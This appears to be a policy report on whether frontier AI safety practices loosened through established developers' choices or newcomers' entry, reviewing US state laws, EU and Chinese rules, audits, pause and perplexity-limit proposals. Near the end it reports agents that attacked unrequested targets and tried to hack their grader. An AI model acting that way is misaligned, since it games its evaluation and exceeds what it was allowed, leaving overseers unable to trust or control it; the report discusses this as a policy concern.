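OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic faced the same newcomers in 2025. If pressure from those newcomers were the main cause of loosening, the three should have changed in similar ways. All three weakened some promises, but OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion while DeepMind added a threshold for manipulation. Anthropic activated stronger safeguards in the same spring that OpenAI was reportedly cutting its testing time. These differences suggest that the companies' own choices mattered a lot.

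The newcomers may still have put more pressure on some companies than on others. DeepSeek's free app competed directly with ChatGPT, while Anthropic earned most of its money from businesses and software developers. OpenAI's transparency score fell more than twice as far as Google's or Anthropic's between 2024 and 2025, as we would expect if the most exposed company loosened most. But Google also had a large consumer business to protect, and three companies are too few to separate the effect of exposure to the newcomers from the effects of the companies' other differences.

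The evidence that competition in general caused the loosening is stronger than the evidence that newcomers in particular did. The release of R1 probably led OpenAI to move faster and contributed to its decision to publish weights. But rivalry among the leaders, which would have existed without newcomers, more easily explains both the rush after ChatGPT and Anthropic's change in 2026.

### How researchers tested this on airlines

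Nancy Rose had much better data when she tested whether financial pressure makes airlines less safe. Her 1990 paper *Profitability and Product Quality*, which covers 1957 to 1986, found that airlines with higher profit margins had fewer accidents the following year.

The one-year delay matters because a crash can reduce profits by scaring passengers away, so Rose couldn't have told cause from effect by comparing profits and accidents in the same year. She also allowed for how much and what kind of flying each airline did, and for the general improvement in safety over time. Even so, good managers might make an airline both profitable and safe, without the profits affecting safety.

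Newcomers would make established airlines less safe by this route only if they reduced those airlines' profits and the lower profits led to more accidents. Rose's result supports only the second step. Established airlines became much safer after deregulation, but this doesn't rule out harm from new competition, because safety could have improved even more without it.

Suppose new competition reduced large jet carriers' margins by 5 percentage points, which raised their accident rate by about 5%. Their accident rate actually fell by 36% after deregulation. Without the extra competition it would have fallen by 39%, a difference nobody would notice in the overall trend.

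Whether the new airlines were themselves dangerous is a separate question, and Barnett and Higgins disagreed with Evans about it. A third study, *New Entrants and Safety* (Kanafani and Keeler, 1989), found no clear sign that new carriers were less safe than established ones. A safe newcomer could still have put pressure on its rivals' maintenance budgets by cutting fares.

To repeat Rose's test on AI, researchers would need a yearly measure of the competitive pressure on each company and a consistent measure of its safety practice a year later. With three established developers and about three years of usable records, they could easily miss an effect as large as the one Rose found.

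## Finding out which developers current rules reach

A law can restrain only the companies it covers. Frontier developers in the United States published their first safety frameworks voluntarily, but in 2026 California began to require them. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws, and the European Union and China have their own rules.

| Rule | Applies from | Who it covers | Maximum fine |
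|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations; most duties apply only if revenue exceeds $500 million | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | January 2027 | Same thresholds, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Illinois SB 315 | January 2027; frameworks and audits from January 2028 | Same thresholds | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
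| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | August 2025; fines from August 2026 | Any company offering such a model in the EU; strictest duties above 10²⁵ operations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| China's rules on generative AI | August 2023, with later additions | Services offered to the public in mainland China, whatever the company's size | 50 million yuan or 5% of turnover |

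### Thresholds in the three state laws

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. DLA Piper expected it to be the broadest law of its kind in the country (*California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models*, 2025). AGORA, a database of AI policies, has the full text (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The law defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or started training, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting those used in later fine-tuning. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, also had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

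Most of the serious duties fall on large developers. Smaller developers must publish a short report with each new model, but it can cover only basics such as the release date, languages and intended uses. They must also report serious incidents and may not punish safety staff who raise concerns. In all three states, the fines for breaking the publishing and reporting rules apply only to large developers, so a startup that published no report would owe no fine, even if its model were the most capable in the world.

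The revenue test also takes time to cover a fast-growing company. Suppose an independent startup releases a leading model in February 2028 and earns $2 billion by December. It had little revenue in 2027, so it doesn't count as large until January 2029. Illinois then gives it another 90 days to hire an auditor, so the deadline falls 14 months after the release.

New York originally defined a large developer by computing power. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that lawmakers replaced this definition with California's revenue test. They also cut the maximum fines by nine-tenths. A first violation can now cost a company $1 million instead of $10 million, and each later one $3 million instead of $30 million.

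SB 53's computing threshold excludes some very capable models. Epoch estimates that DeepSeek would have had to train R1 with nearly 30 times as many operations to come under the law. Meta reached the frontier with Llama 3.1 405B, which it trained with about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, also well below the threshold. California's legislators knowingly left this gap, and wrote in the law that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, might one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation. The state's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to change the law's definitions.

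Outsiders can't easily check who is above the threshold, because the reports don't have to state how much computing power a company used. This should get easier in 2027, when New York and Illinois will require large developers to file a statement naming their main owners and will each publish a list of the companies that have filed. Neither list will include a company that wrongly believes it is exempt.

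### Following a company's own framework

SB 53 mainly requires large developers to write, publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must cover ten topics, including danger thresholds, safeguards, outside testing, the security of unreleased weights and the risks of using a model inside the company. If a large developer breaks its own framework, California's attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation. But the law doesn't set the thresholds or the safeguards, so a company can make compliance easier by promising less.

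xAI shows how much this matters. Had SB 53 been in force in August 2025, when xAI broke its own limit on dishonesty with Grok Code Fast 1, California could have argued that this was a violation. xAI has since removed its numerical limits, so the state would find it much harder to bring the same case today.

SB 53 requires a company that makes a significant change to its framework to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but it sets no standard for how good the justification must be. The law was already in force when Anthropic dropped its pause promise in February 2026, but the 30-day rule was no obstacle because Anthropic published its reasons. The rule would have mattered more for Google DeepMind's 2025 revision, because Google would have had to give a reason for it.

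Competitor clauses are still allowed too. A company that lowers its safeguards under such a clause is following its framework, as long as it meets the clause's conditions. SB 53 does work against these clauses in one way, because its definition of catastrophic risk excludes only information that people can already get from a source other than a general-purpose AI model. The law therefore still covers a danger when a careless rival's chatbot already gives out the same information. But the company decides how to respond to the danger, and could do less because of the rival.

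From 2028, Illinois will require large developers to have an independent auditor check their compliance every year. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* bars anyone with a financial interest in the company from serving as its auditor, and gives the auditor access to unredacted documents. The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a significant step beyond the laws in California and New York.

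*Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) points out that the audits will test whether companies follow their own written commitments. An auditor could truthfully report that a company had kept a very weak promise. Even so, researchers would no longer have to judge compliance mostly from what companies chose to publish. New York's legislature passed a similar audit requirement but dropped it after months of negotiations heavily influenced by the industry.

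### Duties that are the same for every large developer

Other duties in SB 53 don't depend on what a company promised. Each large developer must:

- publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results no later than it releases a model;
- report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger;
- send the state regular summaries of the risks from using its models internally, normally every three months;
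- avoid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk;
- give safety staff an anonymous way to report dangers.

The first of these duties addresses the late and missing system cards of 2025. xAI no longer promises an anonymous channel in its latest framework, but California requires one, so xAI can't remove the duty by editing its policy.

Under the incident rule, the theft of a model's weights counts as a critical safety incident only if somebody dies or is injured. A foreign government could steal a company's most dangerous model, and the company would have no duty to report the theft under this rule if nobody had yet been harmed.

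New York's version is a little stricter. The text published by the New York State Senate (2026) requires companies to describe "in detail" how they handle each topic and to report incidents within 72 hours (the same deadline as in Illinois). According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), the state's Department of Financial Services gets broad powers to write and enforce rules. It could add reporting requirements without new legislation.

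A $1 million fine is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company classified as large, and trivial for OpenAI or Meta. The threat of a public lawsuit probably matters more.

### Enforcement and attempts to override the states

California has already sued OpenAI, though not necessarily over its framework. In August 2026, the state began investigating a security incident at Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. It subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of September, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). It sued in mid-November. *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), the office's announcement of the suit, alleges that OpenAI misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring.

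California also accuses OpenAI of being a public nuisance, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026). Public nuisance law has no minimum threshold for revenue or computing power, so the state could in principle use it against a developer that SB 53 doesn't cover. No court has ruled on the allegations.

The federal government may take some of these powers away. On 11 December 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). An executive order can't repeal state laws such as SB 53, but Congress can override them. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a draft bill by Jay Obernolte,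 a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, that would override state laws for three years. If a similar bill passed in 2027, it could block Illinois's audits before the first one took place.

The dispute was still going on at the end of November 2026. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that the privacy group EPIC had contested every federal move since the order. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three state laws have meanwhile become close to a national standard, because developers offer the same models in every state.

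The federal government has also acted against particular models. The Future of Life Institute notes that the Commerce Department used export-control rules to suspend Fable 5, and that similar restrictions later applied to OpenAI's Sol model. Such orders can stop a release, which none of the state laws can do directly. But officials issue them case by case, so a company can't look up in advance what it has to do. The orders also do little about a Chinese model that anyone can already download.

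### The European Union

The EU AI Act covers any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, regardless of the company's revenue or location. Each company must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. It must also prepare technical documentation unless the model is released under a free and open-source licence.

The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold, poses "systemic risk". The developer must then test the model, assess and reduce severe risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft, even if it publishes the weights. Llama 3.1 405B is above the EU threshold, while Epoch estimates that R1 is at about a third of it. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if it judges the model to be as capable as those above it. Developers of models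 released before August 2025, including Llama 3.1 405B and R1, have until August 2027 to bring them into compliance.

The Commission has been able to fine developers since August 2026. The maximum fine for a company with a turnover of €10 billion is €300 million, a few hundred times what California can seek for one violation.

The EU's Code of Practice gives companies a recognised way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signing is voluntary, but a company that refuses must show its compliance some other way. The Code's safety chapter requires signatories to always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. OpenAI no longer tracks persuasion under its own framework, but it signed the Code in the summer of 2025, so it must still assess much the same risk for European regulators. The Code may help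 explain why Google DeepMind and xAI later added manipulation to their frameworks.

This is the closest Western law comes to a common standard for severe risks. Companies still decide how much risk is acceptable, though the Commission can challenge their decisions. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. The timing suggests the laws had some effect, although reviewers found that some frameworks still lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or clear decision-making authority.

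### China

China sets more of the requirements itself. Its main regulation on generative AI, in force since August 2023, covers services offered to the public in mainland China, with no minimum for computing power or revenue. Companies whose services could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and file their algorithms with the authorities before launch. A technical document that guides these assessments includes a list of questions that a model should refuse, with a target refusal rate of at least 95%, which a company can't lower by revising its own policy.

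These rules reach newcomers as early as established companies, which the American laws don't. But they deal mainly with political content, personal data and labelling, not with frontier risks, and they don't apply to research models that the public in China can't use. (The largest fines in the table come from the law on personal data.)

### Voluntary pledges and who is missing

At the 2024 Seoul summit, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral and Z.ai promised to publish safety frameworks. Alibaba and DeepSeek did not, though DeepSeek joined the Chinese industry safety pledge that December. No regulator can fine a company for breaking either pledge.

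OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed the whole EU Code. As of late 2025, Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek had not signed, and xAI had signed only the chapter on safety and security. Signing doesn't guarantee that a developer will publish a framework, and Mistral had not published one by June 2026. Signatories must give their frameworks to the Commission, but the public may see only a summary.

The newest pledge is the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which six countries and ten companies signed on 9 November 2026. The Next Web reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed, but Google and Meta did not. Google's absence shows that established developers stay out of pledges too. Signatories promise to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate", but the pledge sets no deadlines or common limits on risk.

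Leading companies have also said they would consider slowing down together. Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026 endorsed having the option of a pause, and Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would support one, but none of the three companies offered to pause first. The Future of Life Institute points out that their support depends on several companies in several countries, including China, stopping at the same time under terms that others can verify.

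### Five developers, rule by rule

The table assumes that the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta used more than 10²⁶ operations, which is likely but hard to confirm from outside the companies. DeepSeek's entries use the compute estimate for R1.

| Rule | OpenAI | Anthropic | Meta | xAI | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **California SB 53** | Full duties | Full duties | Full duties, but Llama 3.1 was below the threshold | Full duties | Below the threshold |
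| **New York RAISE Act (2027)** | Full duties | Full duties | Full duties | Full duties | Below the threshold |
| **Illinois SB 315 (audits from 2028)** | Full duties | Full duties | Full duties | Full duties | Below the threshold |
| **EU AI Act** | Strictest duties | Strictest duties | Strictest duties | Strictest duties | Basic duties, reduced by open release |
| **EU Code of Practice** | Signed | Signed | Not signed by late 2025 | Signed the safety chapter only | Not signed by late 2025 |
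| **China's rules** | No public service there | No public service there | No public service there | No public service there | Full duties |
| **Seoul commitments** | Signed | Signed | Signed | Signed | Not signed |
| **Easiest way out** | Revise its framework or use its competitor clause | Revise its framework, as in February 2026 | Rely on its "uniquely enable" test | Keep its promises too vague to break | Stay below the thresholds |

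Being new doesn't exempt a company. xAI is a newcomer, but Grok 3 used about 3.5 times California's threshold for training compute, and the revenue of xAI's parent company, SpaceX, counts towards the $500 million revenue threshold. xAI can now limit its obligations in much the same way as an established developer, by controlling what its own framework promises.

The state laws don't cover DeepSeek because its models cost little to train. We don't have a comparable estimate for V4, its 2026 model, which may have moved it closer to the thresholds. If DeepSeek crossed both thresholds, neither its location nor its open weights would exempt it on paper. All three state laws treat publishing weights as deploying a model, and New York's covers any model operating in the state.

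In practice, location and open release would still protect DeepSeek. An American court would have trouble collecting a fine from a company with no staff or property in the country. A New York business could also run DeepSeek's model on its own computers without writing a framework, because the RAISE Act's duties fall on whoever trained the model. The state could therefore take action only against the Chinese developer.

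OpenAI and Anthropic can't avoid the rules by staying small or moving abroad, but they can change what the rules require of them by rewriting their safety frameworks. SB 53 lets OpenAI weaken or strengthen its framework as long as it explains the change within 30 days, and California can then hold it only to the new version.

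## Choosing a remedy that fits the cause

Loosening, entry, and loosening that entry provoked each call for different remedies, and each remedy can fail in its own way.

### If established developers are loosening

An outside auditor who could read test records and interview staff could settle disputes that outsiders can't settle now, such as whether OpenAI cut its safety testing short in 2025. Brundage and colleagues propose giving auditors this access, along with access to training processes and the inner workings of models.

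One proposal describes four levels of audit. Level 1, the best of current practice, relies heavily on information the company supplies. Level 2, the near-term goal for the leading companies, involves more access and covers the whole organisation. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible, and only at level 4 could auditors rule out serious deception, so for now an audit is more likely to catch a careless company than a dishonest one.

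Companies could also look for a lenient auditor. Anthropic has proposed a system for rating evaluators and assigning them to companies, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. Brundage and colleagues want an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw accreditation, and a waiting period for people who move between auditing and the industry.

An audit can go out of date within weeks, because companies keep changing their models. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, suggests placing outside evaluators inside each company with access like an employee's, much as some bank supervisors work alongside bank staff. Anthropic committed to this unilaterally and has since begun doing it. Evaluators working there every day could notice the small steps that Rasmussen described, each too minor for a yearly audit to pick up. After a few years, though,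 they may start to see things the way the company does.

Publishing a reason for every framework change takes much less effort, but even a well-explained change can loosen safety standards. The reasons would be more useful if companies also stated the most risk they would accept, so that readers could check whether a new rule allows more. But all twelve companies assessed in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored below 25% on setting such a limit.

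A waiting period would restrain companies more than a duty to explain. California's law lets a company weaken a promise first and explain within 30 days. A stricter rule could require 90 days' notice before a company weakens a promise, while letting it strengthen one immediately. Anthropic narrowed its security standard on 14 May 2025, the same month it first had to meet that standard. With 90 days' notice, the stricter version would have applied until 12 August, and Anthropic would have had to meet it or hold back Claude Opus 4. The research threshold Anthropic dropped on 24 February 2026 would have stayed in force until 25 May, so it would have applied to Mythos Preview in April.

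The drawback is that a mistaken rule would also stay in force for three months. Companies might also weaken their promises well before a release. Anthropic has adopted a softer version for the goals in its safety roadmap, saying it will try not to lower a goal simply because it can't reach it.

Staff often learn of a broken promise long before an auditor would, so they need protection when they report one. They should also be protected when they report a serious danger that breaks no promise. In July 2025, an xAI engineer worried about Grok 4's missing safeguards would have had little to report under a rule that covered only broken promises, because xAI's draft framework applied only to future models.

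Apart from protection for reporting dangers, these measures make a specific promise riskier for a company than a vague one. If regulators punished companies for breaking numerical limits, more of them would probably remove those limits, as xAI has. DeepSeek has no framework, so an auditor would have no promises to check. Brundage and colleagues partly solve this by having auditors also compare each company with the industry's best practice, but that is already close to a minimum standard.

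### If less careful entrants are the source

A minimum standard applies to a company whatever it has promised. It needs to apply before the company reaches the frontier, or the company may release its first dangerous model while it is still writing its safety framework. Brundage and colleagues count a model as frontier if it is no more than a year behind the best. Their definition would cover every company in the earlier list of arrivals, including Z.ai and Amazon, which fall outside the four-month limit used in this report. Each would have to practise its safety procedures on weaker models first.

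Regulators could borrow much of the standard from companies' existing frameworks. SaferAI found that the typical company falls furthest short of the best existing practice in governance, which includes who makes decisions and who checks them. A framework combining the best passages from all twelve companies' frameworks would score 75% on governance, while the median framework scores 20%. Other industries have had such arrangements for decades, so a newcomer could copy them.

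Written procedures aren't enough, though, since xAI had a draft framework when it released Grok 4 without meaningful safeguards. Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that Amodei wants government agencies or licensed organisations to test every frontier model for risks such as hacking, loss of control and help with biological weapons. Under his proposal, the government could block a release, or even training and internal use, through a defined procedure. Such a test would probably have delayed Grok 4 until xAI added the filters it described that August.

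Governments could also attach conditions to the use of computing power. A cloud provider might have to see proof of an audit before renting out enough chips to train a frontier model. This rule would apply to a startup before it had released anything. But it would not cover companies that own their data centres, and it might not cover those that train models efficiently, such as DeepSeek.

Export controls limit what foreign developers can buy. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes combining strict domestic rules with controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, a block on China's remote use of data centres, and action against distillation (training a model on a stronger model's answers). This is meant to let American companies slow down without losing their lead. Export controls can delay a foreign company's next model, but they don't make the company test it more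 carefully. Amodei also wants the United States to seek China's cooperation on safety, which the controls may make harder to get.

Purchasing rules target demand for models. In November 2026, the Republican chairs of two US House committees recommended barring Chinese open-weight models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, The Record reported in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026). They named Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor among the companies using such models, and warned that removing the models later would take years, which is a good reason to act early.

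But the ban would depend on where a model comes from, so it would exclude even carefully developed Chinese models and still allow carelessly developed American ones. Brundage and colleagues instead suggest making audits a condition of public contracts, with the strictest terms in areas such as health and defence. That would put pressure on xAI as well as DeepSeek and, unlike a ban, would give Chinese companies a reason to improve.

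None of these rules can recall weights that people have already downloaded. A hospital or a defence contractor may obey a ban on Kimi K3.1 Pro, but a criminal who wants help with a cyberattack won't. The chairs also want to build up American open models, but nobody could recall those either.

### The regulatory-capture objection

Regulatory capture happens when an industry shapes rules to serve itself instead of the public. Critics suspect it in AI because leading AI companies are among those asking for regulation. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, notes that Amodei wants the government to impose his proposals on every frontier company, and that these proposals have been poorly received outside Anthropic.

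Part of the objection is about cost. Suppose, for illustration, that audits, tests and paperwork cost $20 million a year. That would be 0.1% of revenue for a company with $20 billion in revenue, but 20% for a newcomer with $100 million. The established company can easily pay, and it benefits if the newcomer gives up.

The content of the rules can also favour the leaders. Anthropic already publishes risk reports and has embedded evaluators, so a law requiring both would be easier for it to meet than for its rivals. A limit on the speed of progress could help whoever is ahead even more, because it makes overtaking harder. If fewer companies survive as a result, those that remain gain more power over a technology that many people will depend on.

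Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei called for a slower one, and that it was preparing to sell shares to the public. His argument holds even if Amodei is sincere, because a chief executive can fear a danger and still prefer the solutions that suit the company. Karpf objects to letting the industry police itself. He isn't against regulation, since he thinks an unrestrained race for market share and investment is likely to end in disaster.

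The companies can answer that they have asked for rules that spare small developers. In *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), OpenAI's leaders warned against "applying similar standards to technology far below this bar", meaning the bar of superintelligence. Anthropic's policy also says regulators should try to spare smaller developers unnecessary work, as the American state laws mostly do.

Some of the proposals would also burden the leading developers most. A government that can block releases can block Anthropic's, as the Commerce Department did with Fable 5. Amodei also suggests a period of 60 days or more in which a company couldn't use a much more capable new model to improve the next one. Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day version, according to his essay as quoted in *Today's AI safety posts* (Reece, 2026). The more a company relies on its own models for research, the more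 such a wait slows its work.

A rule can help the company that proposed it and still prevent disasters. A model that gives useful advice on making a biological weapon is dangerous whether or not a test for this benefits Anthropic. Support from rivals is weaker evidence of good faith. Karpf notes that OpenAI's Sam Altman and SpaceX's Elon Musk both welcomed Amodei's September plan, but they run leading AI companies too and could gain from the same barriers.

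Exempting small companies from the standard makes regulatory capture less likely, but it also exempts the newcomers that the standard is meant to control. It would be better to exempt weak models instead, and to pay for small companies' first audits with public money or a levy on the largest developers.

The objection is strongest against speed limits, which the leading companies could use to protect their lead. It is weakest against testing for severe dangers, because companies that can afford to train a frontier model can usually afford to test whether it helps people make weapons. In both cases, a public body should set the standard, and it should be able to make rules the leading companies dislike.

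### If new rivals are causing the loosening

If careless newcomers are pushing established companies to cut safeguards, those companies need some assurance that rivals will accept the same limits.

Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed such limits in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* on 30 November 2026. Companies would agree on how far AI may exceed human ability, and would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The limits could rise as safety methods improved. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, OpenAI says shared rules would keep careful companies from falling behind. It also says its own pause in September came "at a real competitive cost".

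The proposed yardstick is perplexity, which measures how uncertain a model is about the next word, or piece of a word, in a text. A model that always gives the correct word a probability of 1 in 10 has a perplexity of 10, while a better model that always gives it a probability of 1 in 5 has a perplexity of 5. Researchers often use the natural logarithm of perplexity, called the loss, which would be about 2.3 for the weaker model and 1.6 for the better one. Under a shared limit, no company could go below a set perplexity until it had the required safeguards.

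Perplexity has one big advantage over computing power as a basis for rules. A company that trains very efficiently, as DeepSeek did, can keep a highly capable model under a computing threshold, but its efficiency wouldn't help it avoid a perplexity limit. OpenAI has also published its own perplexity figures, although its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that they give competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*).

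Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's figures and offered to work on shared measures, but argued that perplexity is a poor basis for a limit. It measures a model after pretraining, when the model has only learned to predict text, so it leaves out much of what makes the model capable. Companies could also game it easily, and such a limit would give them a reason to put more effort into reinforcement learning, a later stage of training.

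That last effect worries safety researchers because, by Amodei's account, the agents in OpenAI's Hugging Face incident attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the system grading them. A perplexity limit could therefore push companies toward the kind of training that OpenAI paused in August.

Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* estimates how much progress would continue under a perplexity limit. Among open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity, scores on Epoch's index rose 52% as fast as the best open-weight scores overall, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%. If the frontier would otherwise gain 20 points in a year, a limit might still allow about 10. Ivanov isn't sure the result applies to closed models, especially if a limit led companies to put all their effort into the later stages of training.

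The more serious gap in OpenAI's proposal is enforcement. Altman and Brockman didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke it. A company that suspects its rivals of cheating still has the same reason to cut corners. Amodei's embedded evaluators could help, and he regards them as the key to verifying any agreement on pace. Perplexity scores are comparable only if every company uses the same text and keeps it out of the training data, so the evaluators would have to check that too.

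Some agreements of this kind would also need government help, because competitors who agree to hold back their products can break competition law. Amodei accepts that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult. Even so, 李's *Altman再呼吁共建行业安全标准* describes a report by The Information that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were discussing a joint standards body in September. Altman said the companies should go ahead even without the government, though he thought global coordination would need government involvement.

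Another option is a pause that starts only if every major developer joins, so a company can sign without fear of being the only one to stop. At a staff meeting, Altman raised the idea of coordinating a voluntary pause with rivals. Siddiqui (2026) expected that agreement might be difficult, in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*.

The arithmetic supports that doubt. If each of the nine companies in the AI Safety Index independently had a 90% chance of agreeing to the pause, the chance that all nine would agree would be 0.9⁹, or about 39%. If only eight had to agree, the chance would double to about 77%. But the company that refused might be the least careful, and Amodei warns that one defector is enough to put the public at risk. Real companies also watch one another, so a single refusal could easily lead to several more.

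New companies would make any such agreement harder to maintain. Moonshot isn't one of those nine, and in early December it was only 93 days behind. If the leaders paused for four months while Moonshot kept up its pace, it could catch up before they resumed. An agreement therefore needs terms for companies that arrive later, and a way to apply them in China.

### Treating the wrong cause

Adding the five companies that arrived later lowered the average score in the AI Safety Index by a full point. If regulators in 2026 had instead blamed OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic for the low average, they might have required every company to honour its existing framework. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral had no framework, so they could have carried on as before.

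Raising the grades of Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral to Meta's level of 1.32 would have increased the average for the eight companies by 0.37. To get the same increase from the three established developers alone, regulators would have had to raise each one's grade by almost a point, from an average of 2.32 to about 3.3, which is higher than any company has ever scored on the index.

The opposite mistake would have been to blame Chinese newcomers for the drop in transparency scores in 2025. In the frontier comparison that includes Meta from the start, the average fell from 51.75 to 32.1. If the United States had responded by shutting DeepSeek and Alibaba out of its market completely, the average for the remaining five companies would still have been only 33.4, because xAI, which had the lowest score of all, is American.

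Even without xAI, the average would have recovered only to 38.25. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta would still have disclosed less than a year earlier, though part of the drop in their scores came from harder questions. Google could still have removed the numbers from its framework that September. A ban might even have made such changes easier to overlook, because the government would have seemed to be dealing with the problem.

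### Remedies that help whatever the cause

Regulators may have to act before they know which explanation is right. Some measures are useful in every case because they depend on how dangerous a model is, not on who made it or what the company promised.

| Remedy | Against loosening | Against careless entrants | Against pressure from rivals | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same independent tests for every highly capable model | Companies can't weaken the test by editing a framework | Applies to a company's first dangerous model | Rivals face the same minimum | Delayed releases and a shortage of skilled testers |
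| Audits against a common standard | Can reveal skipped work | Cover companies that promised nothing | Let companies check that rivals comply | Fees, and the risk of leaked secrets |
| Incident reporting and protection for staff who report dangers | Can expose slippage early | Works without a framework | Gives regulators early warning of a race | Investigating false alarms |
| Stronger public defences | Reduce harm from any model | Work even against downloaded models | Reduce the harm if standards fall | Public money and time |

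Independent testing is the most effective remedy, but it would noticeably slow companies down. If a mandatory test added 30 days to each release and Moonshot didn't have to take it, the leaders would lose about a third of their 93-day lead over the best open-weight model. A test limited to a few severe dangers could be shorter. It would also be easier to defend against accusations of regulatory capture than a long list of paperwork requirements.

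Audits would take longer to set up. Brundage and colleagues warn that the number of auditors has to grow quickly without lowering quality, and a rushed system could turn into box-ticking. A company that passes a poor audit may attract more trust than it deserves. Incident reporting is cheaper and could start sooner. OpenAI called for common measurements and reporting procedures in *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, published in September 2026. Shared measurements would also make it easier to tell whether established developers have loosened their practices or less cautious newcomers have entered the field the next time standards appear to fall.

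Better defences are the only item in the table that helps against a model people have already downloaded. Restricting a new model's release, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, can give people time to build them. This approach requires a leading company to give up some sales and everyone else to use the time well. It also works better against hacking than against biological weapons, because a vaccine takes much longer to develop and distribute than a software patch.
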